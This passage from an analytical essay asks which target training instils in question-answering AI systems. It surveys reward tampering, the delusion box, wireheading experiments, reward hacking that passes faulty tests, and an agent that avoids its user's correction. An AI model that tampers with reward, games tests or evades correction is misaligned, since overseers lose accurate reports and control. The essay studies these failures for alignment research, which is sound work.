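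The third assumption is the hardest to judge. For the chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "a computer on Earth simulates a chess game, and I get reward when one of its memory cells records a win". A language model, however, already knows about computers, annotators and training. Cohen argues that an agent with a detailed model of the real world can represent the near hypothesis with little extra complexity, and that dismissing it without evidence would be a kind of dogmatism that harms performance elsewhere. Even so, Cohen allows up to a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the extremely advanced agents whose developers take no steps to avoid the problem. Cohen deliberately made these estimates optimistic.

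### Reward as evidence

In this argument, a hypothesis about the goal has to predict the rewards that actually arrive, so one misleading reward refutes "the goal is the number on the box". De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, rejects this treatment of reward, mainly for people and animals. De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the agent tries to increase. The paper compares them to signals from the retina, which help us judge how far away an object is, although our judgment is about the object and not the retina.

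An agent of this kind would see the paper in front of the camera and ignore the 1, as we ignore an optical illusion once we know its cause. The test would not rule out the distant hypothesis, because that hypothesis doesn't imply that every reward is correct.

The agent does need to know how rewards relate to the hidden quantity. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent with a similar design can't learn this relation from its data, because it never observes the hidden quantity, so the designers have to specify it. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning goes wrong when the signal is systematically misleading, as when the real aim is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. Graders who share a misconception would cause the same problem for a question-answering system that treated reward as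 evidence of truth.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had already asked what happens when an agent can rewrite its own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program *d* to the box. The world produces an observation *e*, and the agent receives

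o = d(e)

At first, *d* passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that outputs anything. Ring and Orseau compare four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. They argue informally for much of what follows and give proofs only where they could.

| Agent | What counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | A high reward, which arrives as part of its input | Sets the reward to 1 and can leave the rest of its input alone |
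| Goal-seeking | Inputs that indicate it has reached a fixed goal | Feeds itself the shortest series of inputs that would indicate this |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next input | Feeds itself a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids relying on it, because inputs it wrote itself reveal nothing about the world outside |

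The reward-maximizing agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is *r*, it starts by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*). For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is about 0.67.

The prediction-seeking agent's goal sounds like accuracy, since it succeeds whenever its prediction is right. Without the box, it would have to learn how the world works. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes while learning about a world it initially gave probability ρ. Suppose the agent initially gives the true world a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and gives all the worlds that contain a delusion box a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰. It would make about 1,000 mistakes while learning the details of the true world, but only about 20 while learning that it has a box. It can then program the box to output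 only zeros, predict zeros, and never make another mistake.

The agent has made all those later predictions true by changing what they describe, and in doing so it has cut itself off from the world. A question-answering system that aimed to predict its own records correctly could do the same if it could write to them. An accuracy goal prevents this only when the question concerns something the system can't easily change, such as the capital of Australia.

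Ring and Orseau then let the world change the agents' code. The prediction-seeking agent now faces what they call a "cruel dilemma". Something outside might replace its program with one that lets real observations through, and its predictions would start to fail. To guard against this, the agent has to look outside, but seeing real observations also causes prediction errors. The reward-maximizing agent can keep its reward at 1 while watching for danger, so under reasonable conditions it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

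The knowledge-seeking agent does best, but it doesn't have an accuracy goal in the sense used here, because it doesn't need to give anyone a correct answer. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose should also avoid the prediction-seeker's problem, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

Ring and Orseau define each agent as having a particular goal. Their results are about what an agent with that goal would do, and don't address how likely training is to produce the goal.

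### The log and the update

Training affects an aim for the logged copy of the score very differently from an aim for the copy that the update rule receives. Editing only the log earns no reinforcement. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that how well an aim for the logged copy survives depends on the system's abilities.

If the system can't write to the log, it can raise the logged score only by getting a better verdict, which raises both copies of the score. Training then strengthens an aim for a high logged score as much as it would an aim for approval.

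Suppose the system can edit the log and is trained with the update rule that DeepSeek used. It makes 16 attempts at one question, answering correctly in 12 and editing the log instead of answering in the other four. The log then contains sixteen 1s, but the update rule receives twelve 1s and four 0s. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each edit gets −1.73, so editing becomes rarer. If the system instead answered correctly in all 16 attempts and also edited the log in some of them, all the rewards would be equal and the question would have no effect on the weights.

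A goal about the stored score can survive training if the system can't reach the log, or if it edits the log but still does its task. Training tends to weaken the goal if the system can reach the log and stops doing its task as a result. The goal might therefore gain influence early in training and lose it once the system can access more files. After training ends, no further updates can remove it.

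Altering the copy that the update rule receives has the opposite effect. Suppose the question is so hard that 12 honest attempts fail, while four other attempts change their reward to 1. Those four each get an advantage of +1.73, and the honest failures each get −0.58. Once all 16 attempts change their reward, every advantage is zero, and training on this question no longer pushes the system back toward answering it.

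Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple version of this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) Each model completed a task and graded its own work between 0 and 1. In the first condition, that grade was the reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the third, the reward was also external, and the model did not grade itself.

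When Llama's own grade was its reward for writing summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by an average of 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it graded itself but the grade wasn't the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. When Llama classified film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even with the grade as the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got 75% of the problems right.

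This is good evidence that training raises the score when there is an easy way to do it, but much weaker evidence about the model's goal. The model had to write a grade every time, so it could write high grades by chance and be rewarded for them, and a habit of writing "1" would get as much reward as a plan to maximize reward.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues reply that an agent can pursue reward without any incentive to tamper with the program that computes it. That program is the reward function, which takes a state of the world and returns a number. Write S for a state, Θ for the settings of the reward function, and *k* for the present moment. A standard agent tries to maximize

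R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

It scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in place at that time, so it can gain by changing the function. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that maximizes

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

This agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now. They call this current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on machines that can rewrite their own code.

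Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried it in a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, words on the grid state some of the rules, and the agent can change the rules by pushing the words. At first, diamonds earn reward, as the user wants. The agent can make rocks earn reward instead by moving one word, and the grid contains more rocks than diamonds.

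Suppose there are three rocks and one diamond, each worth 1 when the rule favors it and 0 otherwise. A standard agent would expect 3 from changing the rule and collecting the rocks, and 1 from collecting the diamond. An agent that scores plans by the present rule would give the first plan 0 and the second 1.

In the experiment, the standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and earned more reward, while the agent using the present rule left it alone and collected diamonds much better. The second agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could bring to the goal area, and it maximized whichever estimate the current rule specified. It had no reason to change the rule, but if it did so by accidentally moving the word, it could switch to collecting rocks.

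The full paper also considers whether the agent should be designed to take into account that its future self will follow a changed reward function. An agent that does so has a reason to protect its present function, even from its developers. In one version of the grid world, the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. An agent that considers how the correction would change its future behavior avoids the user, while one that ignores this effect neither seeks nor avoids the correction. These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

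As with the delusion box, an unchanged reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the current function gives the resulting view a high score. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the diamonds rather than its camera view. That works only if the function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is close to the problem of building an honest reporter for the SmartVault.

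Cohen's essay makes two criticisms of the reply. First, an agent that plans with a model of the world wouldn't usually model its known reward function as something it could change, so tampering with the function is a "phantom" problem. Second, the real problem is tampering with the inputs, and Cohen considers the proposed solution to it unworkable unless designers can give the agent a perfect model of its environment. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model, but they accept that the reward function would have to interpret that model's beliefs.

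The approach also requires "query access", meaning that the agent can find out how the present reward function would score an imagined outcome. This is easy to picture for a coding task with fixed tests, but when a person judges the answers, the present reward function includes that person. A system that chose answers by predicting how the judge, as she is now, would rate them would have no reason to alter the stored score, but it might still choose a false answer that she would accept. The reply also doesn't predict what ordinary training produces. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that most reinforcement learning algorithms have an incentive to tamper with the reward function.

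### Aiming at a score the system has never seen

Most question-answering systems don't receive their reward as an input. Training uses the reward to update their weights after they finish an answer. This raises the question of how such a system could come to aim at a score it has never seen or altered.

A pretrained language model could learn about its score from text, since its training data includes descriptions of training, rewards and log files. It can then represent the score much as it represents a city described in that data. But being able to represent the score doesn't make it the model's goal.

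Cohen gives a reason why reward might become a trained model's goal. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, an agent must treat the score on the screen as evidence about what it should be doing, find out what raises the score, and then do that. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy in games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. The argument is strong when applied to systems that see feedback while they work, but weaker for a system that answers one question and stops. It also doesn't settle whether trained models pursue reward at all, which some researchers deny.

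On Hear This Idea, Cohen also responds to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favors people who leave many descendants, yet few people explicitly aim to do so. Cohen replies that evolution is slow, works only through real lives, and has not had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training program could use a model of the world to generate imagined situations, including ones where reward no longer depends on the usual route to it, and train a system on those. The system could then learn to tamper without ever having done so.

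The best reply is that a program that learned to estimate value entirely from honest answers may give a low value to an imagined act of tampering. *Reward Function Design* points out that some reinforcement learning systems judge a new plan with a learned estimate of its value, and the true reward function plays no part until they have carried the plan out. Imagined training has the same limitation. A reward model that follows the distant hypothesis gives the imagined tampering no reward, while one that follows the near hypothesis gives it full reward. Since nobody has ever tampered, the data fit both, and the result depends on the initial bias that Cohen's third assumption is about.

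Defenders of the stored-score view can answer that it doesn't require any tampering during training. A system that aims for a high stored score will give good answers when it has no other way to get one, and training reinforces those answers. But the same answers also reinforce an aim for approval, and often an aim for truth. Training favors the stored score over approval only where the software records the grader's verdicts wrongly and the system can predict the error.

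That advantage may be small. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, aiming for approval earned all 1,000 points. If the software reversed the verdict on five of those questions, and the system could predict which, aiming for approval would earn 995 points and aiming for the number used in the update would still earn 1,000. If the system couldn't predict the faults, it could do no better than aim for approval. A working route to the reward would change this calculation, because a system that found one by accident could collect full reward on every question, including those it couldn't answer.

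## The view that no single target is selected

The arguments for truth, label match, approval and the stored score all assume that training gives a system one thing to aim for. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged a common reason for expecting this. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations inside the network led to the rewarded output, which doesn't imply that the network will come to pursue reward.

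### What a reward does to the weights

The argument starts from the update rule. In the simplest policy-gradient method, when a system gives answer y to question x, the training program computes

change in weights = η × A × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here η is a fixed step size, A is the answer's advantage, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that makes this answer more likely. Only A depends on the grader. If an answer's advantage is +1.73, the weights move 1.73 times as far toward it as they would if an annotator had supplied the same answer as a label. The number scales the update but is never given to the network as a goal. Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* therefore describes reward as, roughly, a control on the learning rate for each piece of data.

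Suppose one system says "Canberra" because it associates the word with "capital of Australia", and another says it after working out what the grader will accept. Both get the same advantage, but the update strengthens a different computation in each. Turner makes a similar point about a well-known program that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game. Training had directly reinforced driving in circles, so the case doesn't show that a system will decide on its own to raise its reward.

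Turner has since limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient training, in which nothing searches for actions with a high predicted reward. Some systems do search, such as the SmartVault, which chooses the actions with the best predicted rating and so optimizes a predicted score by design.

Critics reply that the restriction leaves out the most important cases. A language model can plan because it has learned from a huge amount of text by people who plan, even though the rule that updates its weights involves no planning. If the model also understands its training, it can plan for a high score, as Cotra's Alex does. Training then reinforces this planning, and the system starts to resemble the agents that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyze.

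Turner accepts part of this. The 2024 essay says the strongest counterargument is that human brains learn by reinforcement, and people often care somewhat about something close to reward. When a commenter described very long training on varied tasks scored by outcomes, Turner agreed that training for agency might well produce this kind of caring. Turner also wrote that nobody had trained an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. That claim is weaker now, because *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, reports reasoning about reward that emerged in training without anyone planting it.

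The critics' reply shows that a system can come to plan around reward, but not that it must. A person may know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still refuse it because of other things they care about. Turner's argument removes one reason to expect reward-seeking, but it doesn't support truth as the target either, because it leaves open which computations training strengthens.

### Separate motives that add up to a good score

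An AI's motives may be a mixture. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the word "kludge" for a set of motives that together earn maximum reward, though none would alone. A question-answering system might learn such a mixture.

| Kind of question | How training scores it | What the system learns to do | What it does in a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | A fixed answer key | Recall the fact | Gives the fact even when it could tell that the key is wrong |
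| Essays | A reward model based on annotators' preferences | Write in the style annotators like | Keeps that style for a reader who dislikes it |
| Code | Automatic tests | Write whatever it expects to pass the tests | Adds a special case to satisfy a faulty test |

Only the coding behavior in this table clearly involves an accuracy goal, and its target is approval by the test program. The recall and style behaviors could both be habits. No single target would therefore describe the system correctly for all three kinds of question.

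The parts of a mixture can also conflict. Suppose a user asks for a program that prints the capital of Australia, but supplies a test that expects "Sydney". The system's trivia habit would lead it to print "Canberra", while its coding motive would lead it to print "Sydney". Which answer it prints depends on which features of the request activate which motive, and its scores on ordinary trivia and ordinary code don't measure that.

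A motive may be active only in some contexts, or it may always be active but rarely make a difference. For example, a system might always be willing to satisfy a faulty test, but this affects its code only when a test is faulty. The essay gives a real example of the first kind, a model produced by Anthropic researchers that cares about reward hacking when it writes code but behaves well in chat.

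A mixture could also be mostly the motive the developers intended, with a few exceptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, aiming for truth earned 940 points and aiming for approval earned 1,000. A system that aimed for truth but had memorized the judge's preferred answers to the other 60 questions would also earn 1,000, so developers couldn't distinguish it from one that aimed for approval by looking at reward alone.

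Another advantage of mixtures is that a habit suited to one context takes less computation than reasoning about the grader each time, and may be more reliable.

### Why varied training favors general motives

On 1,000 new questions with the same proportion of bad verdicts, the system that relied on memorized exceptions would drop to 940 because those exceptions wouldn't apply. A system that could predict the judge would still score 1,000. *The behavioral selection model* compares this advantage to pretraining, where general patterns are reinforced more than the memory of any single text because they help predict many texts.

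*Physics of RL* develops the idea in a toy model. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about reward or uses a skill specific to that task. Both methods can eventually earn full reward. Each improves faster the more often the system uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks.

A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose training includes 1,000 attempts at each of *n* kinds of question, and the system reasons about its grader in 1% of them and uses a habit specific to that kind of question in the rest. If reasoning about graders carries over fully between kinds and habits don't carry over at all, each habit gets 990 attempts of practice and reasoning about graders gets 10*n*. That is 30 attempts for 3 kinds of question and 3,000 for 300. The two get equal practice at 99 kinds, or at 999 if the system starts out reasoning about its grader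 in only 0.1% of attempts.

Similarly, in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it wins. This holds only if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division of attempts into two types.

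Variety also favors truth over narrow habits, since truth is as general a target as approval. Reward-seeking in the toy model isn't a single target either. The model's author says the system might be thinking about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or what number is in a particular memory location. The model could therefore be right that a general motive will win without predicting whether that motive targets approval or the stored score.

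### The effect of the starting mixture

When two motives earn the same reward, the one that starts out stronger tends to win. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 analysis from an AI safety research group, explains why. Each motive has an adjustable parameter that sets its probability, and training changes that parameter in proportion to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the motive's probability, rᵢ is the reward it earns, and r̄ is the average reward. Equally rewarded motives have the same value in the brackets, so the more probable one gets the larger push.

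Suppose a system acts on an aim for truth 20% of the time and an aim for approval 10% of the time, and both always earn 1. In the other 70% of attempts it follows a useless habit that earns 0. The aim for truth at first accounts for two thirds of the successes. Under this rule, with very small updates, its share is about 83% by the time the system succeeds in 90% of attempts, and about 93% by the time it succeeds in 99%. If the two starting rates were swapped, the aim for approval would have those shares instead. The developers would see the same success rates in both cases.

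A motive that starts out strong can also delay one that gets more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work solves 80% of tasks and cheating gets full reward every time. A system that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly. With enough further training it learns to cheat, because in this model the motive with the highest reward always becomes dominant eventually. Random sampling makes the outcome less predictable, because a few early successes at cheating can start the same feedback even in a system that rarely cheats at first.

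*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives experimental evidence that rare strategies can disappear. It describes models that could usually succeed with a "key" but sometimes did better by switching to a "hammer". When the switch appeared in at most 1 of every 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. Because training kept rewarding the key, it also cut the models' small initial probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. When the switch was less rare, runs with the same settings could end differently.

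That experiment is about actions, and a motive is harder to lose this way if it often leads to the same answers as rival motives. In Geodesic's model, several motives can support one answer, and all of them gain when it succeeds. Geodesic calls this "motivational superposition", meaning that no single reason explains the system's answer. It cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which language models with deliberately mixed motives behaved much as Geodesic's model predicts, but cautions that nobody has yet shown that this happens in ordinary training.

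### The frog and the fly

Even when a single internal signal controls a choice, it may be unclear what the signal is about. Philosophers encountered this problem when they tried to explain how a brain state can represent something. Teleological theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which is usually understood as what the state was selected for by natural selection or a similar process, such as learning.

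The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses the standard example, a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This feeds the frog because many such things are flies. The brain signal that triggers the tongue could represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it makes a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third.

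Jerry Fodor objected that a history of selection can't determine which target was selected. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies is as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The same objection applies to a question-answering system with an internal signal that marks one candidate answer as "right". If the labels, the grader and the software were always right during training, the history of rewards fits all four targets.

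The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. This reply rules out some readings of the system's signal. For example, if true answers happened to be shorter than false ones but the grader ignored length, shortness would play no part in earning reward.

It doesn't single out one of the four targets, however, because each is a link in the same causal chain. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in biology. A gene changes an antelope's hemoglobin, which lets its blood take up more oxygen, which lets the antelope reach higher ground and richer pasture. All of these effects helped the gene spread, so they all seem to be part of its function.

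In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal represents what had to be true for past uses of it to succeed. Millikan calls whatever uses the signal its consumer. The frog's feeding system contributed to survival only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the signal represents food. For the question-answering system, the answer depends on who or what the consumer is. If it is the part of the network that turns the signal into an answer, its use of the signal led to reinforcement only when the score was high, which favors the stored score. Millikan also allows the consumer to be another creature, as when a beaver slaps its tail and other beavers dive for cover. If the consumer is a user who relies on the answer, and developers keep systems whose answers serve users well, the theory favors truth.

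Critics object that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. The frog benefits only if the fly carries no infection and no crow is waiting nearby, so the signal might have to represent all of that. Similarly, a system might have to aim for the equally odd goal of "a high score, provided that the log is intact and nobody cancels the training run". Millikan can exclude conditions that don't vary with the signal, such as gravity. Reliable grading might count as one of them, which would make truth a possible target again even when the consumer is inside the network.

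In Karen Neander's theory, the signal instead represents what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but can't detect nutrients, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Neander adds a rule that the signal doesn't represent the light reaching the frog's eyes, because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

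When a language model answers, the grader's verdict and the stored score don't exist yet, and the label is in a file the model usually can't read, so none of them can cause its signal for that answer. The signal depends on the question and on what the model learned from text, which depended partly on facts about the world. Under Neander's rule, the signal might then be about the facts rather than the text, because the model responds to facts by responding to text. But what people write also depends on what they believe, so the theory doesn't settle whether the signal is about truth or common opinion.

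Neander's theory is also limited to perception and similar simple cases. As the encyclopedia notes, we can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow has never caused such a thought. A system could represent a future verdict in the same way, so the verdict's timing doesn't rule it out as the system's target.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the indeterminacy problem since Fodor raised it in 1990. Others accept some indeterminacy. David Papineau, for example, thinks there may be no single right answer for creatures that don't have separate beliefs and desires.

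### Teleological theories and language models

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on human feedback can connect a language model's outputs to the world. They distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader tasks it performs by predicting tokens. Developers often instruct the people who rank answers to favor truthful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives the model the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, so a false answer is a misrepresentation even if the model often gives false answers. They compare these errors to the frequent false alarms of prey animals, which often detect predators that aren't there.

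The argument is weakest where it moves from the raters' instructions to the model's function. The instructions mention truth, but the reward depends on what the raters believe and on how well a reward model predicts their rankings. The function "produce statements that raters judge to be truthful" fits the same training history, which is Fodor's objection again. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward model never saw the passage the questions were about, so it is hard to see how training could have given the language model the function of answering them truthfully.

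*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their training data and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the theory differently, treating training as a kind of artificial selection in which the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. When a system learns by imitation, the loss compares its outputs only with the labels, so a strict reading favors matching the labels as the target, even where they contain typing errors. But the paper also argues that a model can reduce its loss by representing something else internally, such as the board in a game. A model that predicts labels by representing geography could likewise have states that are about geography.

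*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that it is hard to find a function involving the outside world in pretraining alone, where the task is usually to predict a missing word. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the whole approach. According to the paper, a person who is asked for directions has the possible routes in mind before she speaks, whereas a model computes probabilities for the next token, adds a token and repeats the process. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has no beliefs about meaning and no intention to communicate.

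None of these accounts shows that a system has an accuracy goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't choose actions because it expects them to make blood flow. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that they aren't attributing any conception of truth to language models. Under their theory, an answer can count as an error even if the system that gave it was aiming for approval or acting from habit.

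### Predicting what the system will do

Philosophers who disagree about what the frog's signal represents still agree that the frog will snap at a moving pellet and ignore a fly that lies still. We can predict this without settling what the signal represents, because we know which features trigger the tongue. Similarly, a question-answering system's behavior in new cases depends on which internal variable drives its choice and what raises or lowers that variable.

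*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for one candidate. It defines the value of a partly written answer as

V(s) = the expected value of r, given s

where s is the text so far and r is 1 if the finished answer earns the reward and 0 if it doesn't. The paper describes V as the probability of reaching a correct answer, and suggests that a capable model may contain neurons that track it. With a perfect grader, such a neuron would track truth and reward equally well, so its name wouldn't tell us which. With a faulty grader, researchers could see which one it followed.

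They would also have to show that the neuron affects the answer. Suppose a system has learned that Antarctica is the largest desert and then learns that the answer key lists "the Sahara". If the neuron's activity for "the Sahara" then rises, the neuron isn't tracking only truth. If the system still answers "Antarctica", and artificially changing the neuron's activity doesn't change that answer, something else determines it.

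The Cold Takes *Appendices* to Cotra's essay on the training game describe a way to test predictions about which goal training will produce. Researchers would first show that a model can recognize red objects, and then reward it for approaching them. Before looking at the result, they would predict that it will learn to approach purple objects instead, because that is a more natural goal for training to produce. Cotra says that many successful demonstrations like this, in different areas, would be persuasive. In a similar test for question-answering, researchers would reward answers that are both true and approved, predict which property the system will follow, and then test it on questions where the true answer and the approved answer differ.

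If the system has a mixture of motives, researchers would need to run such tests separately for trivia, essays and code, and on requests that combine them. A system that follows the facts on trivia could still write code that prints "Sydney" to pass a test.

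## How mistakes in labels and grading change what is learned

When labels contain no mistakes, a rule about the facts and a rule about the labeling process can fit them equally well. Mistakes make the rule about the labeling process fit better. In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, "whatever makes User2 press the button" accounts for both the strawberries and User2's mistakes, so for a capable enough system it fits the labels better than a rule about strawberries does.

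On this argument, the problem may appear late. A system that knows little psychology might learn about strawberries first, and the rule about User2 would fit better only once the system could predict her mistakes. Forbidding rules that mention User2 might not help, because a capable system could find properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a model of her reactions.

Christiano and colleagues worry less about label errors than Yudkowsky does, because they see many ways to remove or tolerate them, and because training might select the human simulator even if the labels were perfect. They also point out that if training has an inductive bias toward the direct translator, that bias can outweigh a few errors.

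### What 300 wrong labels are worth

A made-up dataset shows how small that number might be. It has 10,000 questions with two options each, and 300 of the labels are wrong. Of these, 200 are slips that nothing in the question predicts. The other 100 are wrong because the annotators always choose the more famous place when asked which of two places is larger.

Suppose one rule gives the true answer a probability of 97% on every question. A second rule, the label-predictor, does the same except on the 100 patterned errors, where it gives 97% to the annotators' wrong answer. If a rule gives a label probability p, that label adds −ln p nats to the rule's loss.

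| Labels | Loss of the truth rule | Loss of the label-predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 9,700 correct | 295 | 295 |
| 100 patterned errors | 351 | 3 |
| 200 slips | 701 | 701 |
| Total | 1,347 | 1,000 |

On each patterned error, the label-predictor gains ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5 nats. The total gain is 348 nats, or about 500 bits. If each extra bit of description halves a rule's starting probability, the label-predictor ends up more probable than the truth rule whenever its description is less than about 500 bits longer. The gain grows with the data, while the descriptions stay the same length. With 100,000 questions and the same error rates, the gain would be about 5,000 bits.

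If the label-predictor took only 20 more bits to describe than the truth rule, four patterned errors would cancel the truth rule's advantage. Christiano and colleagues similarly estimate that if developers needed only 10,000 examples to train an honest reporter, they could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking or discarding the few examples that push the reporter most strongly toward the human simulator.

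A rule could list the slips as exceptions, but picking out 200 questions from 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits, and the list would save only about 1,000. The ideal calculation therefore rewards predicting errors from something in the question, but not memorizing them.

Fitting the mistaken labels also doesn't require a model of the annotators. The rule "give the true answer, but choose the more famous of two places" would get the same loss as the label-predictor, and it is probably much shorter than a description of what people believe. A few systematic errors might therefore produce a truthful system with exceptions rather than a human simulator.

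With a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, confidence no longer affects the score. The truth rule scores 97% and the label-predictor 98%.

### Why training need not follow the calculation

The calculation compares complete rules using all the data. Gradient descent adjusts the weights without making that comparison. It starts from a pretrained model and takes small steps that improve the score on the current examples, and developers stop it after a limited time, so it may never reach the rule with the best total. Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a wrong answer that the model never gives.

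Krestnikov tested whether description length matters by training models on both correct multiplication and a false rule that added a constant to each product. The rule took its constants from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Longer tables take more bits to describe, so if description length mattered, models should have favored the correct solution more strongly as the table grew. In an 86-million-parameter model, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that the preference for correct answers depends on description length.

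Whether the model could learn the pattern in the wrong answers mattered more. Wrong answers that depended on a single digit had pushed the correct share below 45%. When they depended on two or three digits, the share was about 49% in a model with 474 million parameters. When they depended on all the numbers in the problem, no model learned the pattern, and the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors. The lower shares may partly reflect less confidence in the arithmetic. Still, a pattern too hard for the model to learn had about the same effect as random errors, which fits Yudkowsky's view that predictable errors start to matter once a system can predict them.

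### Twelve verdicts about former states

Yudkowsky suggested studying the problem in a toy model where User2 makes regular mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026) did something similar with real language models in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". Each model typically trained on 750 questions and was then tested on about 750 new ones. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. The graders included an answer key, five language-model judges about the same size as the trained models, a much stronger judge (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5) and graders with planted errors.

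Grading mistakes specific to single answers barely affected how the models answered new questions. One planted grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no model could work out. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, because the models had memorized which ones it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance. The results with real judges were nearly the same. A judge accepted the wrong answers of the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

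Correct verdicts also transferred little. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a rule that samples 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and abstains on the questions where its answers agree least. Models trained with the answer key were no better than this rule at choosing which new questions to answer. The grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

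A judge's low confidence in a whole category of answers did transfer to Llama. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, that did not appear in its training questions. The training set had 17 questions about other former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. One judge, based on Qwen3.5-9B, accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct, and it rejected 11 of those 12. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before.

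To check that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance made a grader that copied the rejections of a more lenient version of the judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them all. It abstained on 8% of all new questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so the overall rate would not have revealed the loss. With a stricter copied grader, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

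When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in the runs with the strict Qwen judge, Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not lost the ability to name them.

The table puts several kinds of error on one scale, dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

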